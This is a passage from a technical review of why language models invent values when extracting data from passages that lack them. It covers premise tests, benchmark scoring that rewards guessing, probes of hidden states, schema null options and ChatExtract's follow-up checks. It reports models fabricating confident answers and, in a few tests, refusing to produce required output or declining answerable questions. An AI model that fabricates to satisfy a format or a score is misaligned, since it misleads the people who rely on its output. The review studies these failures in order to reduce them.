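A model may also be less likely to notice that information is missing when it has something to use in its place. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this with word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Each item asked for something that could not be worked out from the problem, and added a premise that the problem did not support. One problem gives a number of objects but no price, and the question asks for the total in dollars.

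The premises varied in two ways, which produced four combinations (a 2×2 design):

- A usable premise supplied a number for the calculation ("Given that Jones sells each of them for $3"), while an inert one did not ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio").
- The premise concerned either a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentioned.

Madiraju gave four models 150 items for each combination. A response counted as flagged if it stated that the question lacked the necessary information, and as committed if it gave an answer anyway. Some responses did both, and some did neither.

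| Model | Person in the problem | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Committed, inert premise | Committed, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | yes | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | no | 86.7% | 64.0% | 29.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | yes | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | no | 69.3% | 55.3% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
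| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 90.7% | 79.3% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | yes | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | no | 92.0% | 84.0% | 23.3% | 38.7% |

With a usable premise, every model flagged the gap 8 to 30 percentage points less often and committed to an answer 9 to 37 points more often. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Within each model family, the drop in flagging was smaller for the larger model but did not disappear.

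In the item about Jones, the model responded that the problem contained no financial information when given the birthplace, but when given the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42. It didn't mention that the price came only from the question.

Madiraju notes that the second response may be legitimate conditional reasoning. The words "given that" introduce a premise to accept and work from, and no prompt in the main experiment told the models to reject unsupported premises. The experiment therefore shows that models' tendency to check a premise unprompted depends heavily on whether they have a number to work with. It does not show that they fail at a check they were asked to make. Some responses to SQuAD passages are harder to defend because they attributed the invented premise to the passage.

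Further experiments gave mostly similar results. Gemma-4-E2B flagged 94.7% of missing facts when a question about a SQuAD passage asked for the fact, but only 52.7% when the question asserted it. The two Qwen models flagged at least 94% either way, so the effect appeared in only one of the three models on these passages. Madiraju also altered a number late in Gemma-4-E2B's worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The model then reached the right answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing.

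The scoring is a weakness because a program classified the responses by matching phrases, and a person checked only 40 of them. That check exposed a faulty rule, which Madiraju corrected before calculating the results above.

Madiraju then had the same models judge whether the answers in worked solutions followed. Some solutions lacked a necessary step, and others included an invented fact. The judges accepted between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step. Madiraju had expected them to be more lenient toward invented facts, but the three smaller models treated both defects about equally. The largest flagged 29.3% of the solutions with invented facts and only 4.7% of those with missing steps. A judge could reasonably accept a solution if the missing step was easy to infer, so the acceptance rates may overstate the judges' errors.

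As a simple remedy, Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Instead, the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This result comes from one prompt on one small model, so other ways of checking may still work.

Applying these results to data extraction is an inference. In Madiraju's test, the user supplied the unsupported number. In a data-free passage such as the invented sentence about alloy Q7, the source itself contains the 30 GPa figure, but that figure is a measurement of something else. Extraction prompts also usually tell the model to use only the text, which Madiraju's main prompts did not.

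Several earlier results fit the same pattern. Polak and Morgan's models returned nothing from sentences without numbers, and about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions matched the plausible answer in the paragraph. GPT-3 may have done the same when it labelled "Hendrix" as a place. But these results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model misreads the passage and mistakes the number or name for the requested information.

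### Training and tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection. In post-training, developers refine this base model, partly to reduce false statements.

Their argument about pretraining connects generating a valid response with judging whether a response is valid. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so anyone can use it as a judge by accepting responses above a certain probability and rejecting the rest. If this judge accepts wrong responses, the model gives them a substantial probability and will sometimes generate them. If it rejects valid responses, the model gives them too little probability, and most of the remainder goes to wrong ones. Either way, errors in judging imply errors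 in generation. Kalai and colleagues prove the following inequality:

Generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are at the judge's threshold. Pretraining tends to make it small. The judging error comes from a test in which half the responses are valid and half are random errors.

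A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors (V/E) is about 0.005. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudged 20% of responses, it would generate a wrong date at least 39% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version in *Nature*, contrasts one-off details like these with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not make errors unavoidable.

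Data extraction differs from recalling birthdays because the prompt contains the text needed to answer. It is closer to another example in the 2025 paper, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model for the task rather than missing knowledge. If models make the same type of error on passages without data, better models could eliminate it.

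The second part of the argument is that post-training does not remove the errors because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

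They propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t set at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only above 90% confidence.

People's preferences may also lead models to invent answers. In a common form of post-training, human raters compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can reward a plausible made-up answer over an admission of ignorance.

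There is some direct evidence that changing the reward changes a model's behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers. Further training with a different reward raised its abstention accuracy on 1,000 test questions from 79.4% to 83.4%. The prompt already included an instruction to stop if information was missing, which may explain the high original score.

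The argument about scoring fits extraction less well because it assumes that declining to answer never earns a point. On SQuAD 2.0, declining to answer an unanswerable question earns full credit, and in the standard scoring formulas for extraction, a false record lowers precision. Tuning a model only on such tests would teach it to return null when the text holds no answer. The argument can explain false records only if models that learned to guess on other tests also guess during extraction. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it.

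Current models differ widely in how readily they guess on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, so developers' choices may strongly influence guessing. But the test does not involve extracting data from a text, so a model that seldom guesses on it may still fill in fields that should stay blank.

### Relevant text that does not answer the question

A passage can be about the right subject and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the definition with a question about the famous laboratory whose Room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A text about the causes of 404 errors is highly relevant but insufficient, because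 it never mentions a laboratory.

Joren and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. They found that models declined fewer questions once they had such text:

| Model | Declined without text | Declined with text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

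Some of this drop is desirable, because the added text answers some of the questions. In a more telling comparison that isolates insufficient text, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open-weight Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. They suggest that any added text increases the model's confidence. They do not state whether both figures cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the increase.

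In Joren and colleagues' tests, the leading models also answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Sometimes the model knew the answer from training, and sometimes the text supplied the one fact it was missing. Other questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. These correct answers are useful to a person who wants an answer, but in a database of what papers report, each would be a false positive, like diamond's bulk modulus supplied from memory.

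Joren and colleagues' questions also differ from extraction in that they let the model combine the text with its own knowledge. An extraction prompt that forbids outside knowledge might make models less likely to answer when the text holds no answer. Even after Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

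If surplus text makes false answers more likely, removing it should reduce them. The test on UK funding announcements weakly supports this, since giving the model only the most relevant sections raised its accuracy by just 2.4 percentage points.

Models can also make the opposite error and decline to answer when the evidence is complete. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model with 9 billion parameters checks claims against retrieved passages. In its main set-up, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted, although the model had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself declined to give a verdict in 15 of these 33 cases, and the program's validation rules overturned its definite verdict in the other 18. Added checks can therefore discard correct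 answers as well as false ones.

### Internal signs that the answer is missing

Alternatively, a model may detect that the text lacks the answer and give one anyway. Researchers investigate this by examining the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, or piece of text.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as whether the passage answers the question, from the numbers in a model's hidden states. A researcher trains it on examples with known labels and tests it on new ones. If it predicts well, the hidden states contain information about answerability that a simple classifier can read. That alone does not show that the model uses the information when it writes its reply. The probe may also have learned something that tends to accompany a missing answer, such as little overlap between the words of the question and the passage.

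Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on 800 examples from each of three datasets, half of them unanswerable. They used the hidden state at the first token of the model's reply. As a control, they trained other probes on the first layer, which represents words before the model has related them to their context. These are the F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions with Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters:

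| Dataset | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, prompt mentioning unanswerable questions | Probe, first layer | Probe, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 39.4 | 90.4 |
| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 42.2 | 87.3 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 15.1 | 78.3 |

MuSiQue contains questions that require several facts. Both probe columns come from the plain prompt, where the model's replies did worst. The last layer therefore held much information about whether a question could be answered that did not appear in the replies. The other two models gave similar results, and a probe trained on one dataset still performed well above the first-layer control on the others.

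To test whether the model used this information, Slobodkin and colleagues removed the part of Flan-UL2's hidden state that a linear probe could read. The F1 score of its replies on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. (The starting score differs from the one in the table because this run considered three candidate replies at a time.) So the information did influence the replies, but not enough to prevent most of the errors. One of the lower-ranked candidates often acknowledged that the question was unanswerable, and choosing that candidate whenever it appeared raised the score from 50.1 to 65.4.

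In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for a simpler signal in two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, which gave them a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a new question's hidden state lies along this direction, the more likely the question is to be unanswerable. On data similar to the data used to compute the direction, this method caught 83.6% of unanswerable questions with Llama and 81.9% with Gemma. An ordinary probe did slightly better on that data, but its performance fell by an average of 30.2% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

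Lavi and colleagues then shifted the models' hidden states along this direction while they ran. A strong push one way made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. The opposite push reduced these figures to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction affects whether a model declines, but strengthening it did not help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

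### Why the signal may not prevent an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and declining. Before a model produces its first token, it scores every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive margin favours answering, and the sign of this margin matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases.

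Averaged over the models and three datasets, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But the margin was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, meaning the models leaned toward answering those questions.

Nguyen and colleagues next identified the components of each network that influenced the margin, a median of 5.2% of those they examined. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured declining. Even for unanswerable questions that the model went on to decline, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the corrective signal exists but often comes too late and is too weak.

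Moderately strengthening the parts that favoured declining reduced false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions. It also made the models decline more of the answerable questions, 41.5% instead of 32.0%. Removing the parts that supposedly favoured answering unexpectedly made the models answer more often. Besides pushing toward an answer, those parts seem to help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

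A small classifier given the contributions of all these parts separately was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin. It also cut the share of answerable questions wrongly declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained information that their final scores did not fully reflect.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models that write out their reasoning also show signs of recognising an unanswerable question as they reason, but often fail to decline it in the final answer. The paper proposes running a probe after each stretch of reasoning and intervening when the probe detects that the question is unanswerable. In the Qwen3-4B-Thinking experiment, however, such an intervention barely changed abstention accuracy, which was 79.2% with it and 79.4% without it.

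A different mechanism may operate when the model recalls facts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues that one model declines to answer by default unless internal features indicating a familiar name suppress the refusal. A passage about a well-known material such as diamond might suppress it in the same way, but the finding concerns recalled facts rather than the contents of a passage.

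The hidden-state research has limits that matter for extraction. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers cannot repeat it on closed models such as GPT-4. Most of the models studied are small, and the questions come from reading tests. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes earlier evidence that classifiers that detect errors from hidden states do not transfer to every task. Lavi and colleagues inspected 100 of their method's apparent errors and found that 26 came from wrong labels in the datasets, while 53 were real failures of the direction, the internal signal their method uses.

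### Which causes a second question could address

If a request presupposes an answer, a follow-up question should help as long as "no" is an ordinary reply to it, as in "Does the text give a bulk modulus for alloy Q7?" The question "Given that the bulk modulus is 30 GPa, is the unit correct?" repeats the presupposition and supplies a usable number. Madiraju's results suggest that a model would be less likely to question the value when asked this way.

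The guessing explanation also predicts that verification questions should help. When a model is asked whether an extracted value is in the text, "no" is a definite answer that can be correct, so a habit of avoiding "I don't know" should matter less. Kalai and colleagues' inequality offers some further support, since it implies that a model can judge responses more accurately than it generates them. But the judge in their proof uses the model's probabilities, and a model's written answer to a verification question may be less accurate.

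There is less reason to expect a second question to help when insufficient text prompted the wrong answer, because the misleading passage is still in the prompt. Removing the passage first would address this cause more directly. A narrower question could still help. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined only 18.6% of questions when it had retrieved text, but it was 93% accurate on a separate set of 115 examples when its only task was to judge whether the text was sufficient.

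The hidden-state evidence suggests that if the model already has information that the answer is missing, asking whether the passage contains the answer could bring that information into the reply, much as Slobodkin and colleagues' extra instruction did. If the model has instead misread the applied pressure as the bulk modulus, it has no such information and may well confirm its mistake.

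## Letting the model answer "none" and filtering passages first

A verification question deals with a false record after the model has written it. Several measures that use fewer resources act earlier. A program can discard passages before extraction, the schema and the prompt can let the model report that a value is absent, and developers can train models on passages with nothing to extract.

### Dropping sentences without numbers

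If the user wants measurements, a program can discard every sentence without a digit before a model reads anything. Polak and Morgan did this, and in their group's sample of 100 papers the filter removed no stated values. It saved money but did not improve precision, because the models returned nothing from those sentences anyway.

A filter that keeps only passages containing digits discards those whose numbers are all spelled out. The documentation for ellmer, a tidyverse package that connects the R programming language to language models, includes the test passage "They call me Li Wei. Nineteen years young." OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra correctly returned an age of 19, but a digit filter would have discarded the passage before it reached the model.

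### Asking whether the passage contains the property

ChatExtract next asks the model whether the sentence contains a value of the property. If the model rejects a sentence that does, the record is lost, because the sentence is not passed to any later step. A data-free sentence that gets through this relevance filter reaches the extraction step as text that supposedly holds a value, and the model may then return one or more false records.

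Polak and Morgan did not publish the filter's accuracy on sentences, but their other results put bounds on it. GPT-4 without follow-up questions found about 177 of the 179 true records, so the filter rejected at most two sentences with data. The 237 false records came from roughly 90 passages without data, so the filter accepted at least that many such passages.

They did publish the filter's accuracy on the tables and figures in the same papers. GPT-4 judged each table from its text and caption, and each figure from its caption alone. The table below converts the published percentages into counts and adds the estimates for sentences.

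| Judged by GPT-4 | With data | Data-free | With data, accepted | Data-free, accepted | Filter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 58 | 105 | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| Figures | 45 | 391 | 37 | 9 | 80% |
| Sentences with numbers | 100 | 1,912 | 98 to 100 | about 90 or more | about half at best |

GPT-4 accepted a similar share of the data-free tables (2.9%) and figures (2.3%). Precision was lower for figures mainly because only 10% of them contained data, compared with 36% of the tables. Like extraction, a relevance filter is therefore less precise when fewer of its inputs contain data.

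The figure filter also made mistakes because it used only captions. In many figures, the bulk modulus was written next to a curve of pressure or energy against volume, but the caption did not mention it. Other captions mentioned a fitted equation of state, which has the bulk modulus as a parameter, but the figure gave no value. These mistakes did little harm to precision in the final database because a person would read the data from each accepted figure, whereas no one checks the accepted sentences.

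Two features of ChatExtract probably helped false records get past the filter. The same model judges relevance and extracts the data, so if it mistakes an applied pressure for a bulk modulus when filtering, it may well do so again when extracting. The extraction step also uses the title and the preceding sentence, which the filter does not, so the model can extract numbers from those too. Polak and Morgan kept the passage this short because longer passages reduced precision too much for a small gain in recall.

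A filter would have to be extremely strict to solve the problem by itself. Suppose that 1% of passages contain data, that GPT-4 extracts true records at the same rate as before, and that each accepted data-free passage yields 2.6 false records. To reach 90% precision, the filter could accept only about one data-free passage in 1,300, whereas GPT-4 accepted at least about one in 21.

Developers can also put the relevance question inside the schema. *HUGO-CS* (2026) is a dataset on cold spray, a process that coats surfaces with fast-moving metal powder. The model had to state whether each of several optional steps took place and extract that step's settings, so a "no" explains why the settings are missing.

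### Required and optional fields

A relevant passage may still lack some of the requested fields. If the schema requires a number in every field, the model can't return null and has to supply a false value to fit the format.

The ellmer documentation demonstrates this with a schema for a name, which must be text, and an age, which must be a number. Both fields are required by default. The package's developers ran gpt-5.6-terra on four sentences, first with required fields and then with optional ones:

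| Sentence | Required: name | Required: age | Optional: name | Optional: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like apples | apples | 0 | missing | missing |
| What time is it? | Current time unavailable | 0 | missing | missing |
| This cheese is 3 years old | cheese | 3 | missing | 3 |
| My name is Hadley. | Hadley | 0 | Hadley | missing |

With required fields, seven of the eight values were false. The model took three of them from the sentences ("apples", "cheese" and 3) and fabricated the other four. It put a disclaimer, "Current time unavailable", in one name field, which accepts any text. A number field can't hold a disclaimer, and an age of 0 in a database would look like a newborn's.

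Making the fields optional removed six of the seven false values and kept the true one. The remaining false value was a misassigned age of 3. A null option helps only if the model detects that the value is absent. The schema may have contributed to the misassigned age, since it had fields for "name" and "age" without mentioning a person. The developers note that some cases also need a change to the prompt.

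OpenAI gives a similar warning in its guide to *Structured Outputs*, a feature that makes a model's output follow a schema. Because the model always tries to follow the schema, it can hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it. The feature also requires every field to appear in the output, so a developer cannot mark a field as optional but can allow it to hold either a number or null.

If a schema doesn't allow null, a placeholder may help. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting structured data from images, tells models to fill an unanswerable text field with "#" unless the schema supplies a default. If the field has a fixed list of options, models must choose the first one. A program can find every "#", but if the options for a unit are GPa and MPa, it can't distinguish a placeholder GPa from a real one.

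### A controlled test of the null option

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, kept the input and the question the same and changed only the output format. One type of input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies. Models had to describe the reaction, including its overall sentiment and main themes. They answered in one of three formats:

- ordinary prose
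- JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with null or "insufficient evidence" allowed in every field
- JSON with required fields and no such option

Any definite claim about the replies counted as a fabrication. Each percentage below is based on 40 trials, or 53 for Opus's JSON results.

| Model | Prose | JSON with null option | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
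| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never fabricated an answer when it could decline and always fabricated one when the format didn't let it decline. Haiku's 0% comes from refusing to produce the required JSON, and such refusals would break most extraction programs. Opus also refused in 39 of its 53 trials.

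Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination has weaker support for most of these models. Sonnet and eight of the nine open-weight models fabricated answers in at least 82% of their prose responses, which left little room for the required fields to raise the rate. The null option rarely helped these models. Of the nine open-weight models, only Gemma 4 26B had a fabrication rate below 90% with it.

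The type of field also mattered. In a second test, models had to summarise a customer's phone call without a transcript. With required fields, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials but never invented a customer quotation. It wrote that no quote was available, much as gpt-5.6-terra had done in the name field. Usman therefore recommends adding a "none" option to every required field with a fixed list. The same reasoning applies to a number field, such as one for a bulk modulus.

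When Usman supplied the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. Usman does not report this control with the null option, so it is unclear how many true values the models would miss if they could return null. In the test on UK funding announcements, where the prompt allowed null, the model wrongly returned null for only 4 of the roughly 175 values present, but it still filled in many fields that should have been blank.

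Describing a crowd's mood also differs from copying a measurement, since 12,400 likes are some evidence of the mood. The rates in Usman's test may therefore not apply to numerical data.

### Forcing the output to fit a grammar

Usman's main test requested JSON only through the prompt, whereas many systems enforce the format with constrained decoding. Before the model produces each token, the software blocks every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If an age must be a number, a model that would most likely have written "unknown" still has to produce a digit.

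Even when the grammar permits null, the model may choose it less often. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested this with three small Qwen3 models that had to pick one of ten software tools for a user's request or answer "None". For 200 of the 400 requests, none of the tools was suitable. Picking a tool for one of these requests is similar to extracting a record from a passage that contains no data.

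Lee ran the requests in English and Korean, which gave six combinations of model and language. Compared with free generation, the grammar clearly reduced correct "None" answers in four combinations, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the other two. On requests that did need a tool, the grammar increased correct choices in all six.

In English, when the smallest model had to answer on one line but could write anything, it chose the right tool 16.5% of the time and correctly answered "None" 59.0% of the time. The grammar raised the first figure to 43.0% but lowered the second to 35.5%. In extraction, a similar shift would mean finding more true records but also producing more false ones from passages without data.

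Lee also measured how much probability each model placed on tokens that the grammar would block. Below about 48%, this probability did not predict how much the grammar harmed the answer, but above that the harm rose steeply.

Usman also tried constrained decoding on five open-weight models, with a grammar that allowed them to answer "insufficient evidence" or null. In 200 trials, the models never used this option for the fields that mattered most, which were the sentiment, the themes and the representative reaction. They were able to produce it, since they used it 12 times for the field on how controversial the post was.

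Constrained decoding can also fail on complicated schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues switched from prompts to the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 out of 210, partly because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés. The effect on accuracy varied. On credit agreements, GPT-5's score fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 84.6% to 88.5%.

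### Permission to answer "None"

A prompt can tell the model what to write if a value is missing. In tests by Slobodkin and colleagues, this kind of instruction made Flan-T5 much better at recognizing unanswerable questions.

In *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), GPT-3.5 was asked to extract the names of news sources from users' questions, but the prompt didn't say it could answer "none". When the correct output was an empty list, it got 0.0% of the questions right, while a probe of a model's hidden states got 93.7%. The paper notes that permission to abstain might have narrowed the gap. The scoring also expected an empty list for some questions that did name a source, which made the task harder for any method that simply copied names.

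When a passage holds a single value, ChatExtract lets the model answer "None" for each field. Polak and Morgan suggest the same pattern for additional fields, such as the temperature of a measurement: "If the value is not present type 'None'." If any answer is negative, the program discards the passage. This could lose a true record if the material's name appears much earlier in the paper, but Polak and Morgan found such cases relatively rare. GPT-4 extracted all 52 records from the single-value passages, so being allowed to answer "None" did not cause it to miss any. GPT-3.5 missed six, but the published results do not show whether it answered "None" or rejected the sentences as irrelevant.

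Asking for one thing at a time may also improve overall accuracy. In *UniversalNER*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to find named entities, such as people, places and diseases. A version that handled each type in a separate question averaged an F1 score 3.3 points higher than one that handled all types at once. They suggest that looking for many types together may divide a model's attention too much.

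Telling a model that it can report no data may not help if the output schema requires an answer. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly if there was no reaction data. When the schema's fields were required, four models, including GPT-5.5, still fabricated an answer every time. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, even though the schema did not offer that option. Each model had only ten trials.

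It is less clear how much a prompt should explain about the property itself. Polak and Morgan found that giving the model more information about the property usually made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues did add information while building their benchmark, rewriting ambiguous field descriptions to include other names for the field, hints about its location and warnings about similar values. Such warnings might help prevent misassigned values like the cheese's age, but extra instructions can also backfire, as Madiraju's labelling prompt did, so users need to test any addition on their own passages.

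### Examples with nothing to extract

A model can also learn from examples in which the correct output is empty, and LangChain's *Guidelines* for developers recommend putting such examples in the prompt. The only measured effect described so far is discouraging. In a test by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, an extra disease-free sentence made GPT-3 return more empty answers whether or not a disease was present.

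The evidence is better for examples used in training. Zhou and colleagues built their training data by having ChatGPT list the entities in about 46,000 passages. Every type on these lists was present in its passage, so a model trained on them alone would never see a question with an empty answer. The researchers therefore added questions about absent types, with an empty list as the correct answer. These are the average F1 scores of their model with 7 billion parameters on seven test sets:

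| Questions about absent types | F1 score |
|---|---|
| none | 31.5 |
| types chosen with equal probability | 47.7 |
| common types chosen more often | 53.4 |

These scores do not show whether the examples cost any true entities. Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, report precision and recall separately for a much smaller model, which scores how well each stretch of text matches each entity type:

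| Share of absent types in training | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.3% | 58.1% | 53.3 |
| 50% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 60.9 |
| 75% | 61.1% | 56.5% | 58.6 |

Raising the share of absent types from zero to half increased precision by 13 percentage points and recall slightly. Raising it further to three-quarters lowered both, with recall falling by 3.2 points. Zaratiana and colleagues describe the model trained without absent types as having higher recall, but their figures show this only compared with the three-quarters version. *WhisperNER* (2024), which finds entities in recorded speech, reports its best results with about two-thirds absent types.

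These experiments do not establish the right share for data extraction, where as few as one sentence in 100 may contain data. They also measure whether a type of entity is present, which may be easier to judge than whether a number belongs to the property being extracted.

Developers can make negative examples with little work. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about product manuals. Its developers took 100 training questions, replaced the correct passage with a random one, and had a model write a reply stating that the information was missing. But a random passage will seldom contain a plausible wrong answer. For the bulk modulus, sentences that give only a Young's modulus or an applied pressure would be more like the passages that cause false records. It is unclear whether such examples would teach a model more. In *WhisperNER*, negative examples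 chosen to resemble the positive ones worked about as well as random ones.

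## Follow-up questions that ask the model to check its own extraction

In the bulk modulus test, GPT-4 could reject a sentence as irrelevant or report that a value was missing, but it still produced about 238 false records. ChatExtract's follow-up questions ask the same model, in the same conversation, whether each item it has just extracted is in the text. These questions removed about 222 of the false records.

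### The sequence of questions

ChatExtract works through a paper one sentence at a time. Polak and Morgan arranged its prompts as follows:

1. The program asks whether the sentence contains a value of the property, and moves on if the answer is no.
2. It adds the title and the preceding sentence, and asks whether the sentence gives one value or several.
3. For one value, it asks once each for the value, the unit and the material, and discards the text if any answer is "None".
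4. For several values, it asks for a table of materials, values and units.
5. It then questions every entry in the table. Each question repeats the passage, suggests that the table may contain mistakes, and asks whether the entry really appears in the text and refers to what the table says it does. The model may answer only yes or no.
6. If the model answers no to any of these questions, the program discards the sentence, including any rows that passed.

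All the questions belong to one conversation, so a follow-up question can refer back to the table. The program still repeats the passage because Polak and Morgan found that models attend less to fine details as a conversation gets longer. They required yes or no answers because the models otherwise tended to reply in full sentences, which a program can't easily interpret.

The prompts are blunt. Polak and Morgan propose one for recording the temperature of a measurement that begins, "Give the number only without units, do not use a full sentence." Adding a temperature to the table would also add two follow-up questions per row, one for the number and one for its unit. They did not test the accuracy of this longer version.

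The follow-up questions add less work than you might expect from the list. In the bulk modulus test, GPT-4's tables held at most about 360 records before checking. Three questions per record would make at most about 1,100 follow-up questions, compared with 2,012 relevance questions for the whole set.

Polak and Morgan left out the follow-up questions when they extracted data from tables in the papers, because the data were already structured and they expected few errors. GPT-4 reached 91% precision and 89% recall against 500 values they had extracted by hand. Nearly all the errors came from tables that the conversion to plain text had scrambled so badly that a person couldn't read them either. Asking the model to check its answer against the same scrambled text probably wouldn't have helped.

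### A misleading sentence, step by step

Take an invented sentence with two applied pressures and no bulk modulus:

> We compressed alloy Q7 to 30 GPa and alloy Q8 to 45 GPa and saw no change in either crystal structure.

The model should reject it at the first question. Suppose it doesn't, and then judges that the sentence gives several values. Asked for a table of bulk moduli, it returns two rows:

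| Material | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| alloy Q7 | 30 | GPa |
| alloy Q8 | 45 | GPa |

Both rows would enter the database if the program didn't ask the model six follow-up questions. One is roughly whether 30 is really the bulk modulus that the passage gives for alloy Q7, with a reminder that the table may be wrong. If the model now identifies 30 GPa as the applied pressure, it answers no and the program discards both rows, even if the model doesn't correct the same mistake about alloy Q8.

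The shorter sentence from earlier, in which the experimenters compress only alloy Q7 to 30 GPa, could go through the route for single values, which has no follow-up check. If the model answers 30, GPa and alloy Q7 instead of "None", the false record enters the database.

### Why one "no" is enough

A row enters the database only if the model confirms every entry in the table. The sentences with several values contained about 2.6 records each, so a typical table needs about eight yes answers. Even a small error rate on each question can therefore exclude many true records from the database.

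Suppose that the model wrongly rejects 2.2% of correct entries and that its errors are independent. The chance that a correct table passes all eight questions is then

0.978⁸ ≈ 84%

GPT-4 kept about the same share of the true records in these passages, 105 of 125.

The same arithmetic works against false tables. If the model rejected only 30% of the entries in a table from a data-free passage, the chance that the table would pass all eight questions would be

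0.7⁸ ≈ 6%

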